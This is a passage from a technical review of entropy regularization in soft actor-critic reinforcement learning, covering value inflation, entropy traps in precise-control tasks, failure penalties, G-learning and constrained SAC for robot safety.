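The same inflation hides danger when the robot could end the episode safely. Switching off has a higher plain value than walking on with a 1% risk per step, but walking on has a soft value 15.5 higher, and its soft value stays higher until the risk reaches about 4% per step. A high soft value here can mean that the robot has been rewarded for passing up a safe exit.

Success, like the safe switch, ends the episode and so stops the agent from collecting entropy. An agent that delays its delivery to collect more is also exposed to accidents for longer. If the chance of a fall is 0.1% per step, a robot that delivers in 20 steps falls in about 2% of runs, while one that wanders for 1,000 steps falls in about 63%.

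Negative entropy almost reverses the ranking. Switching off is now best, falling at once comes next, and walking safely forever is worst. The extra penalty for failure that Massiani and colleagues describe has become a reward for it. They trained with fixed temperatures, so no tuning rule pushed their policies towards a negative entropy target. A reward of about 0.5 per step for staying upright would be enough to make the safe walk better than the fall again, and many benchmark tasks include such a reward.

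That reward can hide how little a task penalizes falling. The standard Hopper task gives the robot one point for every step except the one on which it falls, so the main penalty for a fall is the loss of future points. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) removed terminations from SAC and treated the reset after a fall as an ordinary transition to the starting pose. The robot learned to dive forward, fall and start again, because diving is faster than hopping. In most runs its average reward was higher than ordinary SAC's, but its return between resets stayed below 1,000, roughly what it would get by standing still.

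They fixed this by removing the constant reward and penalizing each fall by 500, after which the version without terminations performed as well as ordinary SAC. That version keeps collecting entropy after a reset, so a fall no longer cuts it off. The danger of falling is instead represented by an explicit term in the reward, whose size the designer can set.

A time limit is usually not part of the task. If a robot could have kept walking when time ran out, the critic should still count the next state's value. *OASIS* (2026), a navigation method for mobile robots, keeps the next state's value and entropy at a time limit and drops them only at a true ending. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on legged robots, lists mishandled time limits as one of three failure modes of standard SAC in large parallel simulations.

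The mistake can make a robot look safer even with no entropy in the critic. Suppose the robot can't observe the clock and training cuts every episode at 100 steps. If the code marks the cutoff as an ending, the critic estimates values as if each step had a 1% chance of ending the episode harmlessly. For a robot with a 0.1% chance of falling per step and a penalty of 10 for a fall, the expected discounted cost appears to be 0.48 when it is really 0.91. In a soft critic, the error also removes about half the entropy bonus, so the soft value of the safe walk in the table drops from about 41 to 21 without any change in the robot's behavior.

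### What temperature tuning repairs

Automatic tuning lowers the temperature while the policy's entropy is above the target. The usual target for a single action dimension is −1, and the wandering policy on the chain has an entropy of 0.59, so the temperature falls. Once it drops below 0.085, wandering has a negative soft value again.

The temperature can take thousands of updates to fall. Most implementations adjust $\log\alpha$ with the Adam optimizer, and at a common learning rate of 0.0003, each update moves it by roughly 0.0003 when the updates all point the same way. At that rate, the temperature takes about 2,900 updates to fall from 0.2 to 0.085, and about 8,200 if it starts at 1. Meanwhile, the agent fills its buffer with wandering, and the critic learns values that favor wandering.

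Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind Your Entropy* that every change in temperature shifts the target the critic is learning. The critic takes time to adjust, so one saved halfway through training may include entropy bonuses calculated at temperatures the agent no longer uses.

Tuning can also push the policy's entropy below zero. When the chain policy reaches its target of −1, the entropy term becomes a penalty of $\alpha$ per step, which gives the agent an extra incentive to finish quickly. This is harmless on the chain, but a fall also ends the walking robot's episode, and there the same change produces the results in the last column of the table.

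With discrete actions, entropy can't become negative, so tuning can shrink the inflation but not reverse it. The Atari experiments by Asad and colleagues suggest that tuning often doesn't shrink it enough. With automatic tuning, SAC performed much worse than DQN, a standard method without an entropy bonus, and removing entropy from the critic made SAC competitive. Critics with and without entropy could both do well when the temperature was fixed and tuned separately for each game. Removing critic entropy also helped on 20 other video games with much larger action sets. These results fit reward inflation, but the experiments did not vary how episodes end, so other effects of critic entropy could also explain them.

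### Removing the entropy, or keeping it separate

In a large benchmark comparison, Yu, Zhang and Xu found that including entropy only in the actor's update gave performance and robustness as good as or better than including it in both the actor and the critic. The robustness result is a little surprising, because rewarding future entropy is supposed to be one source of a maximum-entropy policy's robustness. Acting randomly during training may provide much of the practical benefit without a reward for future randomness.

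SACLite is safer for someone who wants to read the critic as a forecast, because SACZero removes the average bonus but not the differences between states. If the walker can move its motors more randomly in the splits than while walking, it can still gain by staying in the splits and collecting an above-average bonus.

SACLite's critic ignores later entropy, so the method doesn't in general find the optimum of the maximum-entropy objective. Asad and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, a related method gets within a distance of that optimum proportional to the temperature. An operator worried about falls may not care about missing the optimum, since the objective includes the entropy bonus that caused the problem.

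*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a fix similar to SACZero. It divides the entropy reward by the number of action dimensions and shifts it to be zero at the target level of exploration. For a policy at that target, prolonging an episode neither increases nor decreases the total entropy reward. The incentive to stall remains early in training, when the policy is usually more random than the target.

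Zhan and colleagues keep the entropy objective and train two critics, one for reward and one for future entropy. The temperature appears in neither target, and the actor combines the two critics when it updates the policy. The reward critic estimates the plain value of the current policy, so an operator can read it without subtracting an entropy term. Separating the critics does not fix the policy's behavior, however, because the actor still gains from a longer or shorter episode.

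The method did well on eight control tasks, with five runs each. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, it averaged 12,542 points against 10,829 for the algorithm it extends. The method also changes how the temperature is set, so the gain can't be attributed to the separate critics alone. For Humanoid and one other walker, Zhan and colleagues made the entropy target 20 times more negative than the default because overly random actions make these robots fall. The high score suggests that strongly negative entropy doesn't necessarily make a robot seek out falls if staying upright earns enough reward.

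Later work has not settled whether entropy belongs in the critic. Kleuker and colleagues did about 27,000 training runs on fourteen tasks, and in continuous control their best results came from critics trained on stored multi-step experience with every entropy term included. They cite work from 2021 that found the same per-step terms destabilizing and kept only the final one. All their SAC variants had entropy in the critic, so the study doesn't test SACLite's central change. It also measured returns, not how accurately the critics predicted reward or failure.

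## Control tasks that need one precise action

Entropy can distort the choice between two routes even when both take the same number of steps. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) study tasks in which only a narrow range of actions works at certain critical moments. When a car slides wide on a bend, for example, only one combination of steering and braking may bring it back. If the policy misses that chance, every action leads to much the same bad outcome, so it can act at random and collect entropy without making the outcome much worse. A soft critic can therefore assign a higher value to the skid than to the recovery.

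### A good state and a doomed state

In their smallest example, the agent makes two decisions. It first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a doomed state. It then picks a second number from the same range. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns +1 and anything else earns −20. In the doomed state, every number earns −1. The discount factor is 0.99 and the temperature $\alpha$ is 1.

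The best plain policy goes to the good state and picks a number near zero. The best soft policy also does well if it gets there, because it spreads its choice over the narrow window and misses only about once in 120 million tries. The plain value of the good state is therefore +0.99 under either policy, which is the reward of 1 discounted by one step. The plain value of the doomed state is −0.99. Soft values add the entropy of the second choice, which is the logarithm of the width that the policy spreads over:

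$$V_{\text{soft}}(\text{good})=0.99+\log 0.2\approx-0.62,\qquad V_{\text{soft}}(\text{doomed})=-0.99+\log 2\approx-0.30$$

The soft value is too low by 1.61 in the good state and too high by 0.69 in the doomed state, which is enough to reverse their order. At the start, the best soft policy chooses the doomed state, where failure is certain, 58% of the time, and the mode policy chooses it every time. The soft value of the starting position is +0.25, while the policy's plain value is −0.16. An agent that always chose the good state would get +0.98.

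In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues give −0.603 and −0.304 for the two options at the start. They discount the step from the start to the second state but not the final reward, which the agent collects one step later. Discounting both gives −0.613 and −0.294. The omission changes the doomed share only from 58% to 57%.

Both routes take two decisions, so episode length doesn't affect the comparison. The units of the action don't matter either, because changing them shifts both soft values equally. The −20 penalty matters only because it forces the policy to be precise. The expected penalty from a miss is negligible, so caution doesn't explain why the policy avoids the good state.

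When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this problem, it did worse than the 58% figure suggests. SAC draws its actions from a bell curve squashed into the allowed range. Such a curve can't cover the window evenly without extending past its edges, so SAC learned a very narrow one, with a standard deviation of 0.027. This further lowered the entropy of the good state, and they estimated numerically that the good state was then worth −1.70 and the bad one −0.49. In the starting state, the center of the bell curve settled in the middle of the half of the action range that leads to failure, and almost every run failed. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

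The result depends on the temperature. If the plain values of two such states differ by $\Delta$, the odds of choosing the doomed one are roughly the ratio of the usable widths times $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$. In the example, where the ratio is 10 and $\Delta$ is 1.98, the probability of choosing the doomed state falls to 16% at $\alpha=0.5$ and to 0.05% at $\alpha=0.2$. Zhang and colleagues note that a designer can restore the trap at any temperature by changing the rewards. But at $\alpha=0.2$, if only the doomed state's reward changes, it has to lie between 0.54 and 1. Success earns 1, so the doomed state would hardly count as a failure.

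Longer tasks are more worrying because the width ratios multiply across steps. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −20, and both routes take $n$ steps. On the successful route, only a tenth of the action range is usable at each step, while on the failing route every action leads to the same failure. Ignoring discounting, the odds of choosing the failing route are $10^n e^{-21/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=0.2$, the optimal soft policy is more likely to choose the failing route than the successful one once $n$ reaches 46. A robot that receives 50 commands per second takes 46 steps in less than a second.

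### Adding the trap to any problem

Zhang and colleagues generalize the example with a construction that they call the entropy bifurcation extension. It starts from any problem with continuous actions and modifies a chosen state $s$ as follows:

1. For each state $s'$ that can come after $s$, add a new intermediate state and a new terminal state.
2. Redirect every move from $s$ to $s'$ so that it reaches the intermediate state first, with the same probability as before.
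3. Split the actions in the intermediate state into two intervals, with widths $w_1$ and $w_2$. Actions in the first interval continue to $s'$, and actions in the second end the episode in the new terminal state.
4. Choose the two widths and the terminal reward. Also give a reward of $(1-\gamma)V(s')$ for continuing, which makes up for the discount on the extra step.

Let $Q_1$ be the value of continuing from the intermediate state and $Q_2$ the value of ending there. As long as ending is the worse option, the plain value of the intermediate state is $Q_1$, whatever the widths. Its soft value is

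$$V_{\text{soft}}=\alpha\log\!\big(w_1e^{Q_1/\alpha}+w_2e^{Q_2/\alpha}\big)$$

Narrowing the first interval lowers this value, and widening the second raises it. The designer can therefore make a good next state look bad, or a bad one look good, without changing the plain value of either.

To make the best soft policy at $s$ follow some distribution $\pi$, the designer aims for soft action values of $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The softmax of these values is $\pi$, and the soft value of $s$ remains $V(s)$, so the values of earlier states don't change. Later states also keep their values, because the construction only adds a step before them.

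The theorem states that any such problem can be extended so that the best soft policy follows any chosen distribution over actions at any chosen state, while the policy everywhere else stays the same. However, two actions with the same reward and the same consequences always have the same soft value, so the designer really controls which next states the policy heads for. A corollary applies the construction to every state at once, which gives the best soft policy the value of the worst policy in the original problem, while the best plain policy is as good as before.

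More data or better exploration would not help, because the theorem concerns the policy that training converges to. The linear bound on lost plain value doesn't rule out this result, because it relies on a finite number of actions, whereas an interval of continuous actions can be as narrow or as wide as the construction requires.

The theorem and corollary prove that such problems exist, but not that they are common. The widths they require can be extreme. Suppose a robot at $\alpha=1$ can choose between a route worth 0 and one worth −10. For a single added decision to make it take the worse route 99% of the time, the useless interval on that route must be about 2.2 million times as wide as the useful interval on the other. Seven decisions in a row with a width ratio of ten would also be enough, so a long series of precise actions is a more plausible source of the problem than a single one.

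### SAC and PPO on six control tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds each and a fixed temperature of 0.2 for SAC. SAC did worse than PPO on three tasks that need precise control:

- a car that has to follow a curved track at high speed;
- a quadrotor, a drone whose four rotor speeds the policy sets separately;
- a small four-legged robot with eight joints.

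SAC did better on the other three: Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing upright and balance; Obstacle2D, in which an agent has to get around a wall; and Hopper. SAC also learned to fly a simplified quadrotor when it controlled only thrust and pitch. When it had to control all four rotors, it always failed, while PPO succeeded.

These scores are total rewards. The car, for example, loses reward in proportion to its distance from a moving target and also for leaving the track. A lower score therefore means worse tracking, but it doesn't give a failure probability.

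The gap between SAC and PPO is also weak evidence about entropy because the algorithms differ in many other ways. PPO learns only from data from its current policy, whereas SAC reuses old data. In these experiments, they also had different batch sizes, learning rates and network activation functions.

Raffin (2025), in *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, traces another SAC failure mainly to the simulator's action range, which has little to do with entropy. The simulator for a four-legged robot declared a range of −100 to 100 for each joint, which allowed a joint to move by up to 1,432 degrees from its default position. PPO starts with small actions and used less than 5% of the range even after training. SAC scales its actions to fill the declared range, so the robots flailed and learned nothing. Cutting the range to 3% of its original size helped a little, and SAC solved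 the task once Raffin also gave it a network like PPO's and a lower initial temperature. Because the fix included lowering the temperature, entropy may have been a partial cause.

Newer versions of SAC have closed or reversed the gap while keeping entropy in the critic's target. *Bridging the Gap* reports that SAC matched PPO on four-legged robots and beat it on humanoids, using reward functions written for PPO. This version of SAC handled time limits correctly, took its action ranges from the robots' joint limits, and used rewards from five steps at a time in the critic's target. Its temperature started at 0.001, which keeps the entropy bonus small. It is still unclear when entropy helps or hurts.

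In *FLASHSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained larger networks with fewer updates and limited the size of the weights, features and gradients. Their version of SAC consistently outperformed PPO across more than 60 tasks in ten simulators, with the largest gains on difficult ones such as robot hands and humanoids. Changing the entropy target made little difference to the final scores. SAC can therefore handle difficult control tasks. But neither study included the car or the quadrotor, and both changed several parts of the algorithm at once, so entropy could still be why SAC failed on those two tasks.

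### A plain critic trained on the same data

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment within SAC. While SAC trained as usual, they trained a second critic on the same stored experience, with the entropy term removed from its target. This critic did not affect the actor, so both critics evaluated the same policy from the same data. The only intended difference was whether their targets included the entropy of later actions, and a comparison with PPO can't isolate that difference.

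They then compared the critics at a moment when the car was about to leave its track. The soft critic gave high values to a broad range of actions, and SAC steered left and kept going, which took the car further off course. The plain critic favored a small range of actions that brake the car and steer it back, and PPO had learned an action in that range. On the quadrotor, the soft critic favored too little upward thrust, while the plain critic favored more thrust from the back rotor, as PPO did.

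Zhang and colleagues chose the individual states in these comparisons, so the comparisons don't measure how often the critics disagree. They also did not check the plain critic's predictions by running each action many times. A critic can be wrong about actions that are rare in its data, and a policy that keeps missing the right action supplies few examples of it. It is reassuring that PPO, using its own data, found actions similar to those the plain critic favors.

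Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) tested whether following a plain critic produces a better policy, which a disagreement between critics doesn't prove. They compared SAC with SACLite, their variant with a plain critic, on other tasks. Four of these tasks involved a robot arm and had no true ending, so entropy could not change the policy's incentive to end an episode. With nine seeds per method, SAC still did much worse than SACLite at pushing a box and at picking one up and placing it.

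SACZero, whose bonus has zero mean, matched SACLite at pushing but not at picking and placing. This suggests that the main problem in pushing was the change in the average bonus during training. In picking and placing, differences in entropy between states probably also misled the policy, as they do in the two-decision example. The harm varied widely between tasks. Across eight further control tasks without a true ending, SACLite did much better than SAC on three and about the same on the rest. On four standard locomotion tasks, the two performed almost equally.

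### Switching between the critics

To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues built SAC-AdaEnt, which trains both a soft critic and a plain one. In each state, it samples several actions from the current policy and compares the two critics' lists of values for them. If the lists are similar enough, the actor learns from the soft critic. Otherwise, it learns from the plain one. The actor's loss keeps its entropy term, so the policy still explores.

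They also tried soft Q-learning, an older maximum-entropy method, and SAC with automatic temperature tuning. The table gives their mean returns with standard deviations. On the first two tasks, scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Car | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
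| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

Switching critics improved both algorithms on both of the difficult tasks. SAC's gain on the car is smaller than the spread between its runs, so the quadrotor result is more convincing. SAC-AdaEnt also steered the car back to the track and lifted the quadrotor at critical moments when SAC had not.

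Automatic tuning helped on the car but hurt on the quadrotor, and SAC didn't outperform PPO on either. Tuning sets one temperature for all states, so it can't reduce randomness only where the task needs precision. Zhan and colleagues raise the same objection and set a budget for the total entropy of a whole run, which lets the policy be precise at some moments and random at others. But their actor's objective still includes future entropy, so the policy still has some incentive to enter a doomed state that allows random behavior.

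Zhang and colleagues don't propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm. To measure how far the critics disagree, it has to estimate their values across the whole action range in every state, which the researchers consider unrealistic in high dimensions. If the right command for each of four rotors lies in a tenth of its range, a random sample has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting the right combination. For a robot with 12 joints and the same tolerance, the chance is one in a trillion. A small sample will usually miss the escape actions that the plain critic values highly.

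SAC-AdaEnt's similarity measure can also miss the disagreement that the method is supposed to detect. The method uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists of values as vectors, so large negative values that both critics share can hide a difference in how they rank actions. For example, if one critic gives two actions −100 and −101 and the other gives them −101 and −100, the critics disagree about which action is better, but the similarity is 0.99995 out of a maximum of 1.

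### When a misleading value helps

On Hopper, the soft critic's distortion seems to have helped. At one point in training, the soft critic rated a risky lean further forward most highly, while the plain critic gave higher values to steadier movements, such as bending the knee and jumping up. SAC leaned forward, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its higher rewards later to such risks. The plain critic estimates the reward from following the current policy after the lean, so its estimate excludes any benefit from skills the robot has yet to learn.

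PPO can fail without this push. In Obstacle2D, the agent earns reward for getting closer to a goal behind a wall and loses 200 points if it hits the wall. PPO settled in front of the wall and its actions became less and less random, even though by its own estimates moving to either end of the wall would be better. SAC found a way around. On Acrobot, PPO swung the arm up but couldn't keep it there, while SAC learned to cancel the arm's momentum.

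SAC-AdaEnt kept most of these gains, but its Hopper scores varied about three times as much between runs as those of SAC at a fixed temperature. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the entropy may offset some of its benefits. The Hopper result therefore supports using a soft critic to guide training, but not using it as a forecast. When the robot first tried leaning forward, the plain critic was still the better predictor of how likely it was to fall under its policy at that point.

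## Cliff, pendulum and hopper tasks in which entropy makes policies safer

In the two-decision example, the soft policy preferred the doomed state because it could act at random there, while the good state required precise actions. Entropy has the opposite effect when dangerous states leave fewer safe actions. On a narrow ledge, most actions lead to a fall, so a policy that stays safe there can't be very random, and an entropy bonus makes the ledge less attractive. Massiani and colleagues find that this can make a trained policy safer if the penalty for failure is large enough.

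### Fewer viable actions, less entropy

A car that is about to hit a wall hasn't crashed yet, but it may be too late to brake. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and a viable action keeps the robot inside that set. Massiani and colleagues study problems with finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics. In these problems, a robot that leaves the viability kernel always fails eventually.

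Suppose first that the robot simply can't take unviable actions. Its policy can then spread probability only over the viable ones, so its entropy in a state $s$ is at most the logarithm of their number:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\le\log|A_{\text{viable}}(s)|$$

Their first experiment is a gridworld in which a walker starts in the bottom-left corner and loses one point per step until it reaches the right-hand column. Three squares in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff, and a fence keeps the walker out of them. The walker has four moves in most squares but only three next to the cliff, so the maximum entropy there is $\log 3$ (about 1.10) instead of $\log 4$ (about 1.39). Walking one row higher takes an extra step but avoids the three squares beside the fence. The entropy gained is worth roughly up to 0.86 points at a temperature of 1, which is less than the point lost on the extra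 step, and up to 3.5 points at a temperature of 4.

In the computed policies, the walker's most likely path runs farther from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target as the temperature rises from 1 to 4 to 8. When entropy is the only reward, a walker that starts on the left heads for the top-left corner and stays away from the target.

The fence also affects squares that don't touch it. A policy that avoids the squares beside the fence has to be less random one square earlier, which makes that square slightly less attractive too. The effect weakens with distance. The policy never completely rules out moves towards the cliff, because that would also reduce its entropy.

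Massiani and colleagues prove that the discounted entropy of the best safe policy never falls as the temperature rises. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the discounted entropies of the best safe policies at temperatures $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own temperature, and adding these two inequalities gives $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)(S_1-S_2)\ge 0$.

They use this discounted entropy to measure robustness because they take it to reflect how many viable actions the policy keeps open in the long run. They reject simply counting the viable actions in the states a policy visits, because most of those actions might lead to states with few viable actions left. Entropy is also an imperfect measure, since adding a second button that triggers the same safe move allows more entropy without making the state safer. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a higher temperature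 reduces failures under disturbances, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

### How large the penalty has to be

Engineers rarely know in advance which actions are viable, so they usually penalize failure instead of forbidding actions. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is enough without entropy. Rewards are bounded, so a robot can gain only a limited amount by failing, and a large enough penalty outweighs that gain. Every optimal policy then avoids failure whenever it can and earns as much reward as any safe policy. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, although very large penalties can make training unstable.

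With an entropy bonus, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly, because the softmax gives every action some probability. Massiani and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, δ-safety, which requires a policy to give each unviable action a probability of at most $\delta$ in every state of the viability kernel. They prove that for any temperature and any $\delta > 0$, all sufficiently large penalties make the optimal policy δ-safe. Raising the penalty also brings the policy's probabilities for viable actions as close as desired to those of the constrained solution.

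A single choice shows why the penalty has to grow with the temperature. Suppose a robot picks between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a fatal one with a reward of $-p$, and the episode then ends. The optimal soft policy fails with probability

$$P(\text{fail})=\frac{1}{1+e^{p/\alpha}}$$

Keeping the failure probability at one in a thousand requires a penalty of $p=\alpha\log 999$, or about $6.9\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. The required penalty is 0.69 at a temperature of 0.1 and 69 at a temperature of 10. If the designer sets the penalty to 6.9, which is right for a temperature of 1, and then raises only the temperature to 10, the robot fails 33% of the time.

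The limit $\delta$ applies to each action at each step, so the risk adds up over an episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a robot that should fail in only one episode in a thousand needs a $\delta$ of about one in a million. This requires a penalty of $13.8\alpha$, only twice the penalty for a $\delta$ of one in a thousand.

Delay has a larger effect on the required penalty. If a robot fails 50 steps after the decision that made failure unavoidable, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the penalty's weight in that decision to 8%, so the penalty has to be 13 times as large. A designer who can detect early that failure is unavoidable can reduce this problem by applying the penalty sooner.

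The mode policy needs a much smaller penalty to be safe than the sampled policy does. In the single choice above, it picks the safe action for any $p$ above zero. At $p=\alpha$, the sampled policy fails 27% of the time and the mode policy never does. Massiani and colleagues prove that once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the mode policy is safe from every state in the viability kernel. A cost critic that correctly predicts the sampled policy's failures would then overestimate the mode policy's failures.

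### When entropy repels from failure and when it attracts

The single choice leaves out what happens afterwards. Let $S_{\text{safe}}$ and $S_{\text{fail}}$ be the discounted entropy that the robot collects after each action, and let $R$ be any extra reward it earns by taking the fatal one. Keeping the failure probability at one in a thousand now requires

$$p\ge R+\alpha\,(\log 999+S_{\text{fail}}-S_{\text{safe}})$$

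Entropy regularization steers the robot away from failure if the robot can collect less entropy after failing than by staying safe. If it can collect more after failing, regularization steers it toward failure, and the penalty must be large enough to offset that extra entropy. The penalty required for the mode policy is the same but without the $\log 999$ term.

The table gives the required penalty for a robot with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and no extra reward for failing.

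| After the fatal action | After the safe action | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | Four viable actions at every step | None |
| Four actions at every step | Four viable actions at every step | 6.9α |
| Four actions at every step | Three viable actions at every step | 12.4α |
| Four actions at every step | One viable action at every step | 33α |

The attraction in the last row resembles that of the doomed state in the two-decision example. Entropy can also attract a robot to a route that is risky but not doomed, as at the earlier fork between the ledge and the open floor. The penalty theorems assume that each action has only one possible outcome, so they don't cover risky routes.

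Massiani and colleagues tested penalties on the cliff without its fence. A walker that falls stays at the bottom forever but can still choose among four moves that do nothing, so it keeps collecting up to $\log 4$ of entropy per step. It also stops losing a point per step. Both make falling quite attractive apart from the penalty. Larger penalties made the sampled policy safer, higher temperatures made it less safe, and a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty. In the high-temperature limit, the walker moves at random, so beside the cliff it steps off about one time in four.

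The minimum penalty for the mode policy, which always takes the most likely move, stayed below 20 at temperatures up to 30. The sampled policy would need a penalty of roughly 200 at temperature 30 to keep its failure probability near one in a thousand per step. At very high temperatures, a walker collects almost $\log 4$ in entropy per step wherever it is, so entropy does little to make stepping over the edge its most likely move.

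### Pendulum and Hopper under added noise

The other two experiments used SAC at fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1. In the first, a motor balances a pendulum that starts upright. The reward is highest at a lean of 40°, and a lean of 90° counts as a failure, with a penalty of 90. The motor is too weak to hold the pendulum at 40°, so the reward draws the policy towards the edge of the viability kernel. With the standard simulator's settings, the motor can hold the pendulum still only up to about 24°.

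The second task was Hopper, a one-legged robot, with its usual reward and a penalty of 500 for falling (the list of training settings gives 300). Massiani and colleagues trained 25 policies at each temperature and saved the version of each with the highest regularized return. They then ran each saved version's mode policy for 100 episodes at each noise level, adding a random disturbance to every action, which they had not done in training. The table shows the share of episodes without a failure.

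| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to ±1 | Pendulum, noise up to ±1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 53% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

The disturbances were large relative to the motor commands, which range from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for Hopper. Raising the temperature clearly helped on the pendulum, but the gain was less regular on Hopper, where results varied widely between training runs. At a temperature of 1, Hopper failed in 11% of episodes even without noise, more often than at 0.1. Massiani and colleagues attribute the variation to training runs that settled on poor solutions.

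The policies became safer partly by doing less of the task. At higher temperatures, the pendulum leaned less and earned less reward. The hopper's gait slowed, or it stood still, which counts as a success in the table. In the gridworld, too high a temperature can keep the walker from ever reaching the target.

In both tasks, a fall ended the episode, which puts them in the first row of the earlier table. The extra penalty from lost entropy can be large. At a temperature of 1, a completely random Hopper policy would collect 2.08 in entropy per step, or up to 208 after discounting over a long episode. A completely random pendulum policy would collect up to 139, which is more than the explicit penalty. The trained policies were less random, so a fall lost them less entropy, but raising the temperature still changed both the preference for keeping options open and the effective penalty for failing.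 A run at low temperature with a larger explicit penalty would help separate these effects.

The experiments also can't confirm a failure rate as low as 0.1%. Even if none of the 2,500 episodes at one setting failed, the true rate could plausibly be 0.12%. But the experiments measure failure directly, unlike Eysenbach and Levine's robustness theorem.

### G-learning and the optimism of noisy estimates

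Regularization had already produced a cautious policy in a cliff-walking task a decade earlier, in work on a different problem. In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) wanted to correct maximization bias in Q-learning, a classic method that updates each value using the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. Early in training, the estimates are noisy, so an action often ranks highest by chance. Even if every estimate is correct on average, the highest one tends to be too high, which makes the learned values optimistic.

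Suppose a robot can choose among ten routes, each with a 1% chance of an accident that carries a penalty of 100. The expected penalty on every route is 1. After 50 trips on each, any one route has a 61% chance of having had no accidents, so at least one of the ten almost certainly has had none. Q-learning picks that route and predicts a penalty of 0. The update passes this error back to earlier states, where it can make a whole region look safe.

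G-learning replaces the hard choice with a soft one, using a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. Over $n$ actions with estimated costs $C(a)$, its estimate is

$$-\beta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_a e^{-C(a)/\beta}\Big)$$

In the example, this gives an average cost estimate of about 0.46 at $\beta=1$ and 0.92 at $\beta=10$, which is much closer to the true cost of 1. But if one of the ten routes were completely safe, the best achievable cost would be 0, and the estimate at $\beta=10$ would be pessimistic, at about 0.82. Fox and colleagues argue that some coefficient in between always removes the bias, but finding it exactly would require knowing the true values, so they start with a large $\beta$ and reduce it in inverse proportion to the number of updates. On small grids with noisy costs, averaged over 100 runs, G-learning had less value bias than Q-learning and several alternatives,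 and learned better policies.

An entropy bonus doesn't have this advantage, because it sums the exponentials instead of averaging them. In the ten-route example, the estimated cost would be −1.8 at a temperature of 1 and −22 at a temperature of 10. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (Pan, Cai et al., 2019) proves that this log-sum-exp estimate overestimates reward at least as much as the hard maximum does, and that averaging the action values with softmax weights never overestimates it more than the hard maximum does.

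In *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, Song, Parr and Carin (2018) tested the weighted average and a G-learning-style update in DQN on six Atari games. On Asterix, a game known for overestimation, the mean score rose from 197 to 8,868 with the weighted average and to 11,204 with the G-learning-style update. The weighted average also lowered the learned values, but too much smoothing can push them below the true values. Choosing an action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another, a common remedy for overestimation, also tends to underestimate values, as *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) notes.

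In the cliff experiment of Fox and colleagues, the walker received a penalty of 1 for each step and 5 for a fall, which also sent it back to the start. It took the move it estimated to be best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Q-learning soon learned to walk along the edge, where random moves sometimes sent it over. Expected SARSA, which accounts for the random moves in its value estimates, kept away from the edge, and G-learning did so even better.

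G-learning avoids the edge for almost the same reason as the walker behind the fence. Ruling out one move in four adds at least $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29, in KL divergence, the same amount of entropy that the fenced walker loses beside the cliff. Under the schedule Fox and colleagues list, $\beta$ was still 4 after the 250,000 updates they plot, so this penalty came to about 1.15 per step, more than the penalty for the step itself.

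As $\beta$ falls further, the penalty disappears and G-learning converges to the same path along the edge as Q-learning. *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Abbeel and Fox, 2021) lowers the temperature separately in each state as the agent updates its estimates there. This is useful when the goal is accurate values, but it also removes the agent's reason to keep away from the cliff in the states it has updated most. Massiani and colleagues advise against lowering the temperature during training if robustness matters.

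## Cost critics and safety filters built on soft actor-critic

In the pendulum and Hopper tasks, the penalty for falling was part of the reward, so SAC's critics predicted a mixture of progress, falls and entropy. Constrained versions of SAC train a separate critic for cost. Several research groups have found that these critics underestimate it, which raises the question of whether entropy is the cause.

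### How SAC-Lagrangian works

The standard method is SAC-Lagrangian, or SAC-Lag. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, describe four updates that repeat throughout training:

1. Two reward critics, $Q_{r,1}$ and $Q_{r,2}$, learn towards SAC's usual target, which includes the entropy of later actions.
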